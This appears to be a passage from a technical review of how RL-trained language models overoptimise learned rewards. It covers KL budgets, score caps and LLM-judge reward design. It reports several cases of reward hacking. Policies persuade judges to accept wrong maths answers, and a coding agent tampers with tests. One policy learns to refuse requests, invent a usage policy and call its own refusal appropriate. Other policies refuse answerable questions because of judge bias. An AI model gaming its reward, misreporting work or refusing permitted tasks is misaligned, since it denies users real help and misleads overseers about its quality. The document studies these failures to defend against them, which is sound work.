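With 300,000 comparisons and a budget of 4 nats, the budget is the tighter limit and caps the gain at 2.8σ. At 20 nats, the budget alone would allow 6.3σ, but the labels still limit the gain to 4.2σ. The last 11 nats add no gain and give the policy more room to exploit the reward model. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a budget that grows like log(*pM*). Ten times as many labels justify about 2.3 more nats, and going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling on the gain by only 0.6σ.

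The recommendation gives only a rough scale for the budget. Aouad and colleagues prove that some set of comparisons achieves a gain proportional to σ√min{*K*, log(*p*√(2*M*))}, provided *p*√(2*M*) is at least 4. At *p* = 0.01, this requires at least 80,000 comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is only 2.0 nats, compared with 8.7 in the ceiling. The two bounds come within a factor of √2 of each other for very large datasets, but at this size the useful budget could be between about 2 and 9 nats.

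The theory also does not predict the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. The reward model in the proof scores each answer at its expected true reward given the labels, so optimising harder against it never lowers the expected true reward. The formula shows where further optimisation stops helping but not where it starts to hurt, because that depends on errors that a real reward model makes and this ideal one does not.

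Real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones. The theory represents this only through *p*, which nobody can measure directly. The budget depends on *p* through its logarithm, so a tenfold error in *p* shifts the budget by only 2.3 nats. The bound also assumes that the comparisons are fixed in advance, so it does not cover labels collected during training.

### Testing the data rule

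To test how the gain grows with *M*, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into up to 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they found the highest average gold reward each proxy could reach with best-of-*n* at any *n*. They also tried *exponential tilting*, which reweights the sampled answers as an ideal KL-regularised policy would.

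The curve *a* + *b*√(log *M*) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain when the labels were noiseless, and about 95% to 96% when noise reversed a third of them. Growth in proportion to √*M* explained only 72% to 80% in the noiseless tests. The evidence for √(log *M*) over log *M* is weaker. The two were statistically indistinguishable for the smallest proxy, but √(log *M*) fit better for the larger proxies when the labels were noiseless.

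These results strongly support diminishing returns to labels, even though the gold scores were not normally distributed. The experiments measured the height of the peak but did not test whether it occurs near *K* = log(*pM*). They also selected among answers from a fixed policy rather than training one. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than selection, so a developer should treat the formula as a starting point and check it against real feedback.

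### When a small KL budget allows unlimited exploitation

The inequality behind the budget half also limits how much a policy can inflate its *proxy* score, but only if very high scores are rare enough. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the reference policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, the average of *e^f* is infinite and the inequality gives no limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that no limit exists in this case, since a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score with a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

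The construction makes extreme answers slightly more common. Suppose the reference policy's answers score above *t* with probability 1/*t*³, and a new policy behaves the same way except that one answer in 100 scores above 1,000. Its average score is about 15 higher, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.15 nats. If instead one answer in 100,000 scores above a million, the average rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the probability of scoring above *t* is *e*^(−*t*), either change would raise the average score by about 10 and produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

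In the heavy-tailed case, the policy almost always behaves like the reference policy, so its true reward barely changes while its proxy reward rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also prove that if the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

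Current reward models seem to have light-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in the scores that two open reward models gave to random text and that one of them gave to a chatbot's output. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. If the chatbot produced the best of these 1% of the time, its KL divergence from its original policy would be 13.35 nats, and its average score would rise by only 0.026. A stronger search might find worse cases.

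A KL budget can be unsafe even when the reward model's errors are light-tailed, because the errors may depend on quality. Suppose a reward model scores excellent and terrible answers exactly but makes large random errors, averaging zero, on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre answers with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation even though reward models appear light-tailed.

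Developers can also measure distance with a *Rényi divergence* of order above 1, which penalises making rare answers common more heavily than KL divergence does. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting such a divergence rules out unbounded inflation for a class of moderately heavy tails.

### KL penalties and early stopping

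A KL penalty can still be very useful in a run of fixed length. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports much better results with a penalty than without one when training against an ordinary reward model. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding, since a policy without a penalty has more time to pass its peak in true reward. A developer who can measure true reward and stop at the peak may gain little from the penalty.

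The penalty cannot correct a wrong ranking. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, explains why from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here β is the penalty coefficient and *R̃* is the proxy reward. If the reference policy is equally likely to write two answers, the trained policy prefers the one with the higher proxy reward. If the proxy mistakenly scores the worse answer 0.1 higher, then at β = 0.04 the trained policy is 12 times as likely to write it as the better one. A larger β weakens this preference but never reverses it.

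The penalty also measures distance from the reference policy, which is a poor guide to where the reward model is reliable. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted answers by whether they contained a token that was implausible given the reward model's training data. They then compared each answer with the initial model's answer to the same prompt. The reward model agreed with a gold model about which was better 75.9% of the time when every token was plausible and 58.1% otherwise, against 50% for guessing. A uniform KL penalty discourages good answers in the reliable region along with bad ones outside it. Dai and colleagues instead lower the critic's estimates only for implausible tokens, an approach borrowed from offline reinforcement learning.

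Early stopping avoids having to choose β, but the developer needs to know when the true reward peaks. The proxy score doesn't show the peak because it keeps rising. Periodic human ratings would show it, but they cost money. A trial run with a smaller policy may help the developer estimate where the peak will be. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model and found that the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. They compared only two policy sizes, so the developer still needs to do a final check on the full-size policy.

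The window for stopping can also be short. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model that began exploiting the reward model after about 1,500 steps. By about 2,600 steps, its answers never beat the starting model's. A developer who checked only every 2,000 steps could have missed the useful part of the run.

### Capping or saturating the score

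Another approach is to stop paying for very high scores. Fu and colleagues pass the proxy score through a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped function that levels off:

$$r_{\text{RL}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

Here *r* is the score of the policy's answer and *r*_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. For a reward model trained on comparisons in the usual way, the result is the model's estimate of the probability that the new answer is better. A lead (*r* − *r*_ref) of 0 gives 0.50, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 5 gives 0.993. Raising the lead from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.01, so the policy gains little from reaching the extreme scores where errors are most likely.

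Fu and colleagues compared this with other treatments on a 2-billion-parameter model, which they trained with PPO, a common algorithm that uses a critic. After one pass through the data, they used a language-model judge to compare the results with the starting model.

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate against the starting model, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
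| Scored by an average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the lead over reference answers | 70.8% |

Clipping failed completely, and the clipped run's answers were more than three times as long as the starting model's. A likely reason is that the clipping range follows the running mean, so the cap rises as the policy's scores increase. A fixed ceiling reduced exploitation in a separate test.

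The sigmoid's advantage over a well-tuned KL penalty is smaller than the table suggests, because these runs used a weak penalty coefficient of 0.005. In the separate test, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid barely improves the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is to keep the policy near its best for longer, which makes early stopping easier. The training reward also levelled off, which gave them a usable signal to stop.

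The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which Fu and colleagues attribute to GRPO having no critic that large rewards could destabilise. The original GRPO rule also divides by the standard deviation, which may undo some of the sigmoid's levelling-off. The sigmoid never changes which of two answers scores higher against the same reference answers, so it cannot remove a bias in the ranking.

A cap can also distort the goal when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward has a ceiling and a floor, so a ruinous loss lowers its reward no more than a large one does.

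### Giving each reward its own stopping point

Many systems add up several scores, and each may stop tracking true quality at a different level. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call this level the score's *proxy point* in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations using two scores. One measured similarity to a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the human one, such as asking a question. An average of other text-quality measures stood in for the true reward.

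Their most successful method trains the policy to stay as close as possible to the reference policy while bringing each score to its proxy point. Each score has a weight, known as a *Lagrange multiplier*, that changes during training. While a score is below its proxy point, its weight rises, so training puts more emphasis on increasing that score. Once the score passes its proxy point, the weight falls and can become negative, which pushes the score back down. This gave better results than a fixed weighted sum, and training for three times as long did less damage.

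The targets have to be accurate. Quality levelled off early when they were 10% too low, and the policy overoptimised when they were 10% too high. The best targets also depended on how the two scores moved together, so finding each target in a separate run gave worse results. Moskovitz and colleagues first needed ten training runs to locate the targets. A later version searched for them within a single run but still had to query the true reward. The method therefore reduces the harm from a reward model but still needs grounded feedback. Moskovitz and colleagues tested it on one small model with two scores, and the search for targets would be harder with many scores.

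### Limiting the situations a policy reaches

A KL penalty usually compares the trained policy with the reference policy at each step, so it can miss small changes that add up over a long task. Suppose a coding agent's reference policy tampers with a test at 0.1% of steps, and training raises this to 1%. The KL divergence is only 0.014 nats per step, but over 100 steps the chance of at least one tampered test rises from about 10% to 63%.

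*Correlated Proxies* proposes limiting the change in the *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. The distance it uses is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, the average under the new policy of

$$\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}-1$$

where μ_π and μ_ref are the two occupancy measures. This distance rises much faster than KL divergence when a policy makes rare behaviour common. Applied to answers, the heavy-tailed example that cost 0.15 nats has a χ² divergence of about 100,000, and the version that cost 0.0003 nats has one of about 100 million.

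If the proxy and the true reward have correlation *r* on the reference policy's behaviour, the gain in true reward, Δ*R*, satisfies

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta\tilde R}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here Δ*R̃* is the gain in proxy reward, and the σs are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. If the correlation *r* is 0.6 and the χ² divergence is 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.17 standard deviations, but a proxy gain of 0.7 does not guarantee any true gain. The developer can calculate the guarantee during training but needs real feedback to estimate *r*.

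The experiments in *Correlated Proxies* used simulators with a known true reward and a chatbot whose true reward came from a larger reward model. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better), with traffic and glucose scores in thousands.

| Task | No limit | Reference policy | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
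| Pandemic response | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

The insulin task shows the largest difference between the two limits. Its proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin, so a policy can give slightly less at each step. Each dose looks ordinary, but the simulated patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A limit on visited states catches this. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of limit are equivalent, so the small gain in the last row comes from replacing KL with χ². The pandemic results show that staying close to a weak reference policy also rules out most of the possible improvement.

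These figures use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward in each case. A developer would have to estimate the true reward from real feedback. The occupancy measure is also hard to calculate for large systems, so the experiments estimated the divergence using a second network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. That network is another learned component, and if it fails to detect a new kind of behaviour, the penalty will be too small where the policy has moved furthest.

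## Limiting what a language-model judge can decide

KL budgets and score caps limit how hard a policy optimises against a learned score. When the score comes from a language-model judge, the developer can also limit which questions the judge decides. A judge can grade almost anything, so developers use judges for tasks that have no tests. But a policy can get a high score from a judge with persuasive text alone.

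### What a policy learns from a judge

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. The model wrote four answers to each question and judged them itself. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using a terse answer format that left little room for reasoning. Zhou then audited the model with an exact check against the answer key, which neither the judge nor the training had used.

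On 1,319 test problems, training with the judge's reward raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the true answer, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy did not widen. The inflation therefore came from the judge's reward and not from DPO. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports a similar contrast. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters gained about 5 points of accuracy when the reward came from true labels and none when it came from a judge. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one answer in which the policy had added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

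The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy follows from two error rates. Let *a* be the policy's accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts (its false-positive rate) and *m* the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

$$\text{gap}=(1-a)f-a\,m\ \le\ 1-a$$

At 20% accuracy the gap can reach 80 points, and Zhou measured 74. When the policies could reason step by step, they were 76% to 88% accurate and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. A judge is thus most exploitable on tasks that the policy mostly fails, which is also where developers most want extra feedback. Even on these tasks, exploitation did not always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a different policy, Google's Gemma, the judge's pass rate rose in only three of five runs.

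Adding judges helped less than one might expect. Zhou tried a panel of three judges from different model families, which accepted an answer only if all three did. After the policy had trained against the single judge, the panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run, and 65% on average across three runs. Two of the judges had played no part in the training but still accepted many of the same wrong answers.

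Shared errors weaken a panel of judges. Suppose a panel accepts an answer only when all three of its judges do. Half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 80% of those and 20% of the rest, or half of all wrong answers. If the judges' errors were independent, the panel would accept 12.5% of wrong answers, but here it accepts 26%. A policy that learns to make only plausible mistakes raises this to 51%. When Zhou used a panel as the training reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger judge not used in training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

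### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons at length before giving a score might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using scores from a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the true reward. They trained smaller judges to predict these scores, which ranged from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score directly, while others first learned to imitate the large model's reasoning. The two kinds agreed with the large model about equally well on held-out answers.

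Policies trained with the direct judges as rewards showed ordinary overoptimisation, in which their scores from the training judge rose while their scores from the large model fell. Policies trained with the reasoning judges earned very high scores from both the training judge and the large model. Giving the direct judges rubrics written by the large model did not eliminate this difference.

Liu and colleagues then read the winning answers. One policy with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment that called the refusal appropriate. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for a chatbot benchmark called Arena-Hard. The policy won about 90% of the benchmark's creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Liu and colleagues had already added a rule to the judges' instructions to discourage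 answers written to game the score.

The experiment supports using reasoning judges only if the large model's score is the real goal. The large model was itself a judge, and the policy exploited a weakness that the large model shared with the smaller judges. Reading the answers exposed the problem, but scoring them with two other models did not. Reasoning judges also need a lot of computing power. Liu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge.

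### Errors in the judge and gaps in the rubric

Many developers give the judge a rubric instead of asking for one overall score. In the general form that Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe, the judge scores each item separately and the reward is a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,s_k(x,y)$$

Here *s_k* is the score on item *k* and *w_k* is its weight. A rubric makes the verdict easier to inspect, but the judge's biases still affect the score on every item. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus noise, and treats exploitation as growth in the average bias during training. Its examples of bias include favoring long answers and answers that claim to be high quality.

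Developers can use a second judge to watch for this growth. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and records the share of items that the training judge marks as satisfied but the stronger judge rejects. A rising share is a sign that the policy is exploiting the training judge, although Zhou's results suggest that two judges can miss the same errors.

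This comparison cannot reveal what the rubric leaves out. A rubric for medical answers might award points for naming a drug, its dose and its side effects. If an answer covered all three but added a false claim about how the drug interacts with alcohol, even a perfect judge would give it full marks, and so would a second judge using the same rubric. Training would favour answers that cover more items, without discouraging mistakes elsewhere. The developer needs to compare whole answers without the rubric, preferably with expert readers, and then revise the rubric.

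### Making the judge answer first

Zhou traced the false acceptances to the order in which the judge worked. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the solution with the candidate answer in view, its false-positive rate was still 71.9%. The rate fell to 1.2% on a set of 128 problems when Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison, even though it could still see the candidate answer.

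The improvement has a simple explanation. If the judge reaches its answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it accepts a wrong candidate only when it has made the same mistake itself. This cannot happen more often than the judge makes mistakes of any kind, so

$$f\le 1-s$$

where *s* is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the candidate got wrong. Zhou's judge solved about 93% of problems, which limits its false-positive rate to about 7%. The 71.9% under the recompute instruction is far above that limit, so the candidate must have influenced the judge's supposedly independent solution.

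Zhou also used this method as a training reward, with the judge solving each problem before it saw the candidate answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Having the judge answer first stopped the reward from teaching the policy to be persuasive, but the policy's accuracy at maths barely changed.

The limit depends on how good the judge's own answers are. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested it on four small Python tasks. A language model wrote eight candidate programs in each of 12 rounds, and the two best-scoring programs seeded the next round. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests measured correctness.

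One task was to merge overlapping intervals of numbers. With an ordinary prompt, 90 of the 96 programs in one run and 93 in another scored highly but failed the hidden tests. The winning program also merged intervals that did not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge identified the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and gave it as a reason for full marks. When the judge had to write its own program first, there were no such failures in either run.

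On a task about reading durations from text, the same change made the results worse. The number of high-scoring but wrong programs rose from 37 and 41 in the two runs to 50 and 75. The judge's own program accepted badly formed durations, so other programs had to accept them too in order to match it. In one run, the programs settled at exactly the judge's own score on the hidden tests.

Gozel recommends asking a judge to solve sample tasks before trusting it to judge them. Opus solved the interval task in one of three attempts, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time. With Haiku as an ordinary judge, only 4 of the 96 programs in a run scored highly but failed the hidden tests. Neither model solved the duration task. A developer should therefore choose a judge by its skill at the particular task, not by its size. Opus's perfect record at rejecting bad interval programs may have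 been partly luck, because the method relied on a single solution from Opus, which usually got the task wrong.

These are small experiments, and the other two tasks showed no exploitation. But Zhou's tests on programming problems support the same conclusion. Answering first made a judge with 1.7 billion parameters slightly worse and helped every larger one. Few developers seem to use the method. Gozel examined 24 default judge set-ups in eight popular evaluation packages and found none that used it. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the candidate already visible, which Zhou had found ineffective.

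### Checking rubric items against evidence

Answering first works when a task has one answer that a program can compare. An essay has no such answer, but some of its requirements, such as length, are still easy to check. A program can count words more reliably than a language model can.

Judges can fail even at comparisons that look mechanical. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* tested judges that were given the correct answer. Some accepted a reply that consisted only of a colon or an opening such as "Thought process:". Training a judge on truncated answers labelled as wrong made it much more resistant to such replies. Ordinary code avoids this weakness where an exact comparison is possible.

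Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, divide the work between code and judgement. One model writes the rubric from the instruction alone, before it sees any response, so the policy's answers cannot influence the criteria. The rubric separates *hard rules*, which an answer either meets or breaks, from *principles*, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. The judge writes and runs short programs to check word counts, forbidden terms, formats and arithmetic. If it lacks evidence that an answer meets a hard rule, the answer fails that rule. The total score is

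$$S=h+\frac{\bar p}{101}$$

where *h* is the number of hard rules that the answer meets and *p̄* is its average score on the principles. The second term is always below 1, so good style can never make up for a broken rule. With two hard rules and one principle, an answer that meets both rules and earns 10 for style scores 2.10. An answer that meets one rule and earns 100 for style scores 1.99.

Policies trained with this 4-billion-parameter system did better on average than policies trained with 8-billion-parameter rubric models that compare answers in pairs. The pairwise model that predicted preferences most accurately produced a policy that claimed to follow the instructions but scored below its starting model on the instruction-following test IFEval. Liu and Wang also found that training the rubric writer to predict preferences improved its predictions but made its rubrics less faithful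 to the task.

The protection is only as strong as the evidence used to judge the hard rules. The judge decides which items need code, and it may decide whether a hard rule is met just by reading. In the examples used to train the judge, 59% of the judgements involved running a program. Wrongly marking one hard rule as met raises the score by more than any improvement in style could.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) also combines rubrics with rules, in this case to train language models that simulate computer environments by predicting what a terminal, web browser or phone would show after an action. Recordings of real environments supply the correct output. In the associated benchmark, a judge rates predictions against real output, while rules test particular capabilities that have definite answers. For example, a rule could check whether a simulated command reports the right number of files, while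 the judge rates how realistic a long error message is. The rules constrain the judge only on the properties they cover, so the developer must still decide how to combine the two kinds of score.

### Adding the judge's score or gating it

Let *v* be the result of a grounded check, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let *j* be the judge's score from 0 to 1. The developer also chooses a weight *w*, usually well below 1. An *additive* reward gives the judge a say about every answer, while a *gated* reward gives it a say only about answers that pass:

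$$r_{\text{add}}=v+w\,j\qquad\qquad r_{\text{gate}}=v\,(1+w\,j)$$

When *w* is 0.1, both formulas give a passing answer a reward between 1 and 1.1. A failing answer gets up to 0.1 from the additive formula and 0 from the gated one. Every passing answer scores higher than every failing one under both formulas, so the additive reward looks almost as safe as the gated one.

A language-model judge is useful because it can distinguish one failure from another. A patch that fixes most of a bug may deserve encouragement even though it fails the tests, and on a hard task a policy may rarely produce anything better. But Zhou's formula is also most open to exploitation on those tasks. A gated reward never rewards a convincing failure, but it also prevents the policy from learning from near misses.

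### When a small weight gives the judge full control

As the earlier example of eight failed patches showed, the original GRPO rule can give an additive judge far more influence than its weight suggests. If every answer in a group fails, the reward for answer *i* is just *w* times its judge score *j_i*, and the advantage is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{w\,j_i-w\,\bar j}{w\,\sigma_j}=\frac{j_i-\bar j}{\sigma_j}$$

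where *j̄* and *σ_j* are the mean and standard deviation of the judge's scores. The weight has cancelled. The table shows the advantages for groups of four answers that score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 with the judge, using a weight of 0.1.

| Results of the grounded check | Advantages, additive reward | Advantages, gated reward |
|---|---|---|
| All four fail | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | none |
| Only the judge's least favourite passes | −0.53, −0.58, −0.63, +1.73 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
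| All four pass | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

When one answer passes, the judge has little effect, as the developer intended. When all four fail, the judge alone determines which answers the policy should imitate, and lowering the weight to 0.01 would leave the first row unchanged. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all four attempts fail 81% of the time. Capping the judge's reward therefore does not limit its influence on the hardest problems.

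Most implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation of the rewards to avoid dividing by zero, as in the formula in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026). The constant limits the judge's influence only if the standard deviation is about as small as the constant.

Gating fixes the problem in the first row of the table but not the one in the last. When every answer passes, the judge's scores alone determine which answers are favoured under either formula. A developer may want this, for instance to favour the more readable of several correct programs. But if the judge's scores differ only by noise, GRPO still turns those differences into a full-sized update.

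Leaving out the division solves both problems. Each advantage is then the reward minus the group's mean, so the advantages in the first row shrink to +0.03, +0.01, −0.01 and −0.03, while the passing answer in the second row keeps an advantage of 0.72. Leaving out the division also changes how much weight training gives to hard and easy problems.

A milder remedy is to set a minimum for the divisor. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, used a floor of 0.05 in an experimental run, after noting that tiny differences in reward could otherwise become full-sized updates. With this floor, the advantages in the first row become ±0.6 and ±0.2 at a weight of 0.1, and ±0.06 and ±0.02 at a weight of 0.01. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so in an all-fail group the standard deviation of the weighted scores is always below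 the floor if *w* is below 0.1. In that range, a smaller weight gives the judge less influence.

The developer can also normalise the two rewards separately and apply the weights afterwards. *JudgePanel* (2026) trains a judge on several rewards this way, using a method called GDPO. In the all-fail group, the check would contribute no advantage, and the judge's largest advantage would be multiplied by 0.1, leaving 0.13. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch. If nearly every group in the batch failed, this rescaling would restore most of the judge's influence, so the developer should still track how often groups fail.

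### Using the judge as a veto

A judge can also act only as a veto, like the cheating detector described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The Beam engineers also added safeguards that do not depend on a judge. They tested each patch in a separate environment, so the agent could not carry over changes it had made to its own machine. They also removed later project history from the repositories because it could reveal the solution.

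A wrong veto can still do harm. If all eight answers in a group pass and the judge wrongly rejects one, the original GRPO rule gives that answer an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. The group would have produced no update without the veto, but now it pushes the policy away from a correct answer.

A judge's consistent bias does not cancel out the way scattered mistakes largely do. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes policies that learned to refuse questions they could answer because the judge was biased against correct answers of that kind. Using several judges did not help when they shared the bias. Developers who let a judge veto answers should therefore check a sample of the rejected answers as well as the accepted ones.

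The Beam engineers gave some other judges no direct control over the reward. When no attempt at a task succeeded, one set of judges investigated whether the task was truly hard or whether the instructions, the environment or the grading was at fault. Another set looked for successful patches that had exploited gaps in the tests, and for hidden tests that required something the task had not specified. The findings helped the engineers diagnose faulty tasks, so a judge's mistake would mostly waste an engineer's time.

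### Judges in large training runs

Developers mostly avoid using judges for tasks that a program can check. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a family of large open models, describes rules and test cases as an effective reward for easily verified tasks. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced reward models that output a single number with the policy itself, which judges by reasoning from rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves both the policy's judging and its answers. DeepSeek says this gives "highly robust scoring" and needs few human annotations.

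A model that grades itself can raise its reward by becoming lenient, as happened in *Soft-SVeRL*. DeepSeek trains the judging ability directly, which may counteract this drift toward leniency if the training examples have reliable labels. It also trains separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then has a single model learn from all of them. This reduces the need to balance judges' scores against test results in one training run.

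Raj and colleagues, at the developer Gnani.AI, trained a 26-billion-parameter judge for English and Indian languages and then optimised an experimental model against it. The model gained 13.2 points on a coding benchmark and 8.8 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, but it lost between 24 and 38 points on tasks that require copying a short passage from a text. Its answers usually still contained the right words, but it had learned to put them in a conversational sentence. When it translated into English, the share of its output in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%.

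Adding a bonus for short reasoning did further damage. The average length of the model's hidden reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's scores kept improving. The judge never saw this reasoning, so its verdicts did not directly discourage the model from cutting it. Raj and colleagues settled on a penalty that applied only above a generous length limit.

They then tried to steady the model by mixing verifiable tasks back in. The judge scored 70% of the prompts, and programs scored the other 30%, which were mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The mixture failed, and they stopped the run after 30 steps. The training system discarded any group in which all 16 answers to a question passed or all failed, which removed 35% to 49% of the groups with verifiable answers. The judge had to rank the answers it compared, so its scores always differed within a group and none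 of its groups were discarded. As a result, the judge scored about 80% of the data the model learned from.

The choice of problems caused much of the loss. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, the chance that 16 attempts all pass or all fail is 44%. At a success rate of 50%, it is about 3 in 100,000. Raj and colleagues estimate that about 40% of their verifiable problems were ones the model almost always solved or almost always missed. They recommend measuring each reward's share after filtering, since it may differ from the share the developer specified.

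The failed run is weak evidence against combining judges with grounded checks in general, because no program checked the answers that the judge scored. The two were used on different prompts. Raj and colleagues later trained the model to imitate its version from before the judge's influence. This restored 81% of the lost performance on the six benchmarks where scores had fallen, and kept about three quarters of the gains in code and mathematics.

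## Using a critic without letting it change the goal

A judge supplies a reward, so its biases change the goal of training. A critic's errors can also change the goal when the trainer bootstraps from the critic's predictions, but not when the trainer uses them only as a baseline.

### A wrong baseline adds noise but no bias

Subtracting a baseline *b*(*s*) from the return changes the average update by an amount proportional to

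$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[b(s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]=b(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}=b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=0$$

The last step holds because the action probabilities sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The first step requires *b*(*s*) to be the same for every action. For language models, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) state in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* that the baseline must be independent of the sampled response, given the prompt.

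Suppose a policy picks a good edit, worth 1, half the time and a bad edit, worth 0, the other half. A single logit sets the probability of the good edit. The gradient of the log-probability is then +0.5 for the good edit and −0.5 for the bad one.

| Baseline | Update after a good edit | Update after a bad edit | Average update | Samples for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
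| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 10 | −4.50 | 5.00 | 0.25 | 36,100 |

With a baseline of 10, every good edit becomes less likely when the policy samples it, but the average update is still correct. The bad critic makes training take more computation.

The proof fails if the critic's baseline for a response depends on that response. A critic that took the finished patch as input and predicted its test result perfectly would make every advantage zero, and the policy would learn nothing. Choi and colleagues predict rewards from the policy's internal activations, which carry information about the response. So they sample two responses to each prompt and use the activations from each one to predict the baseline for the other.

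### How bootstrapping lets errors in

The simplest bootstrapped advantage replaces all rewards after the next step with a prediction:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

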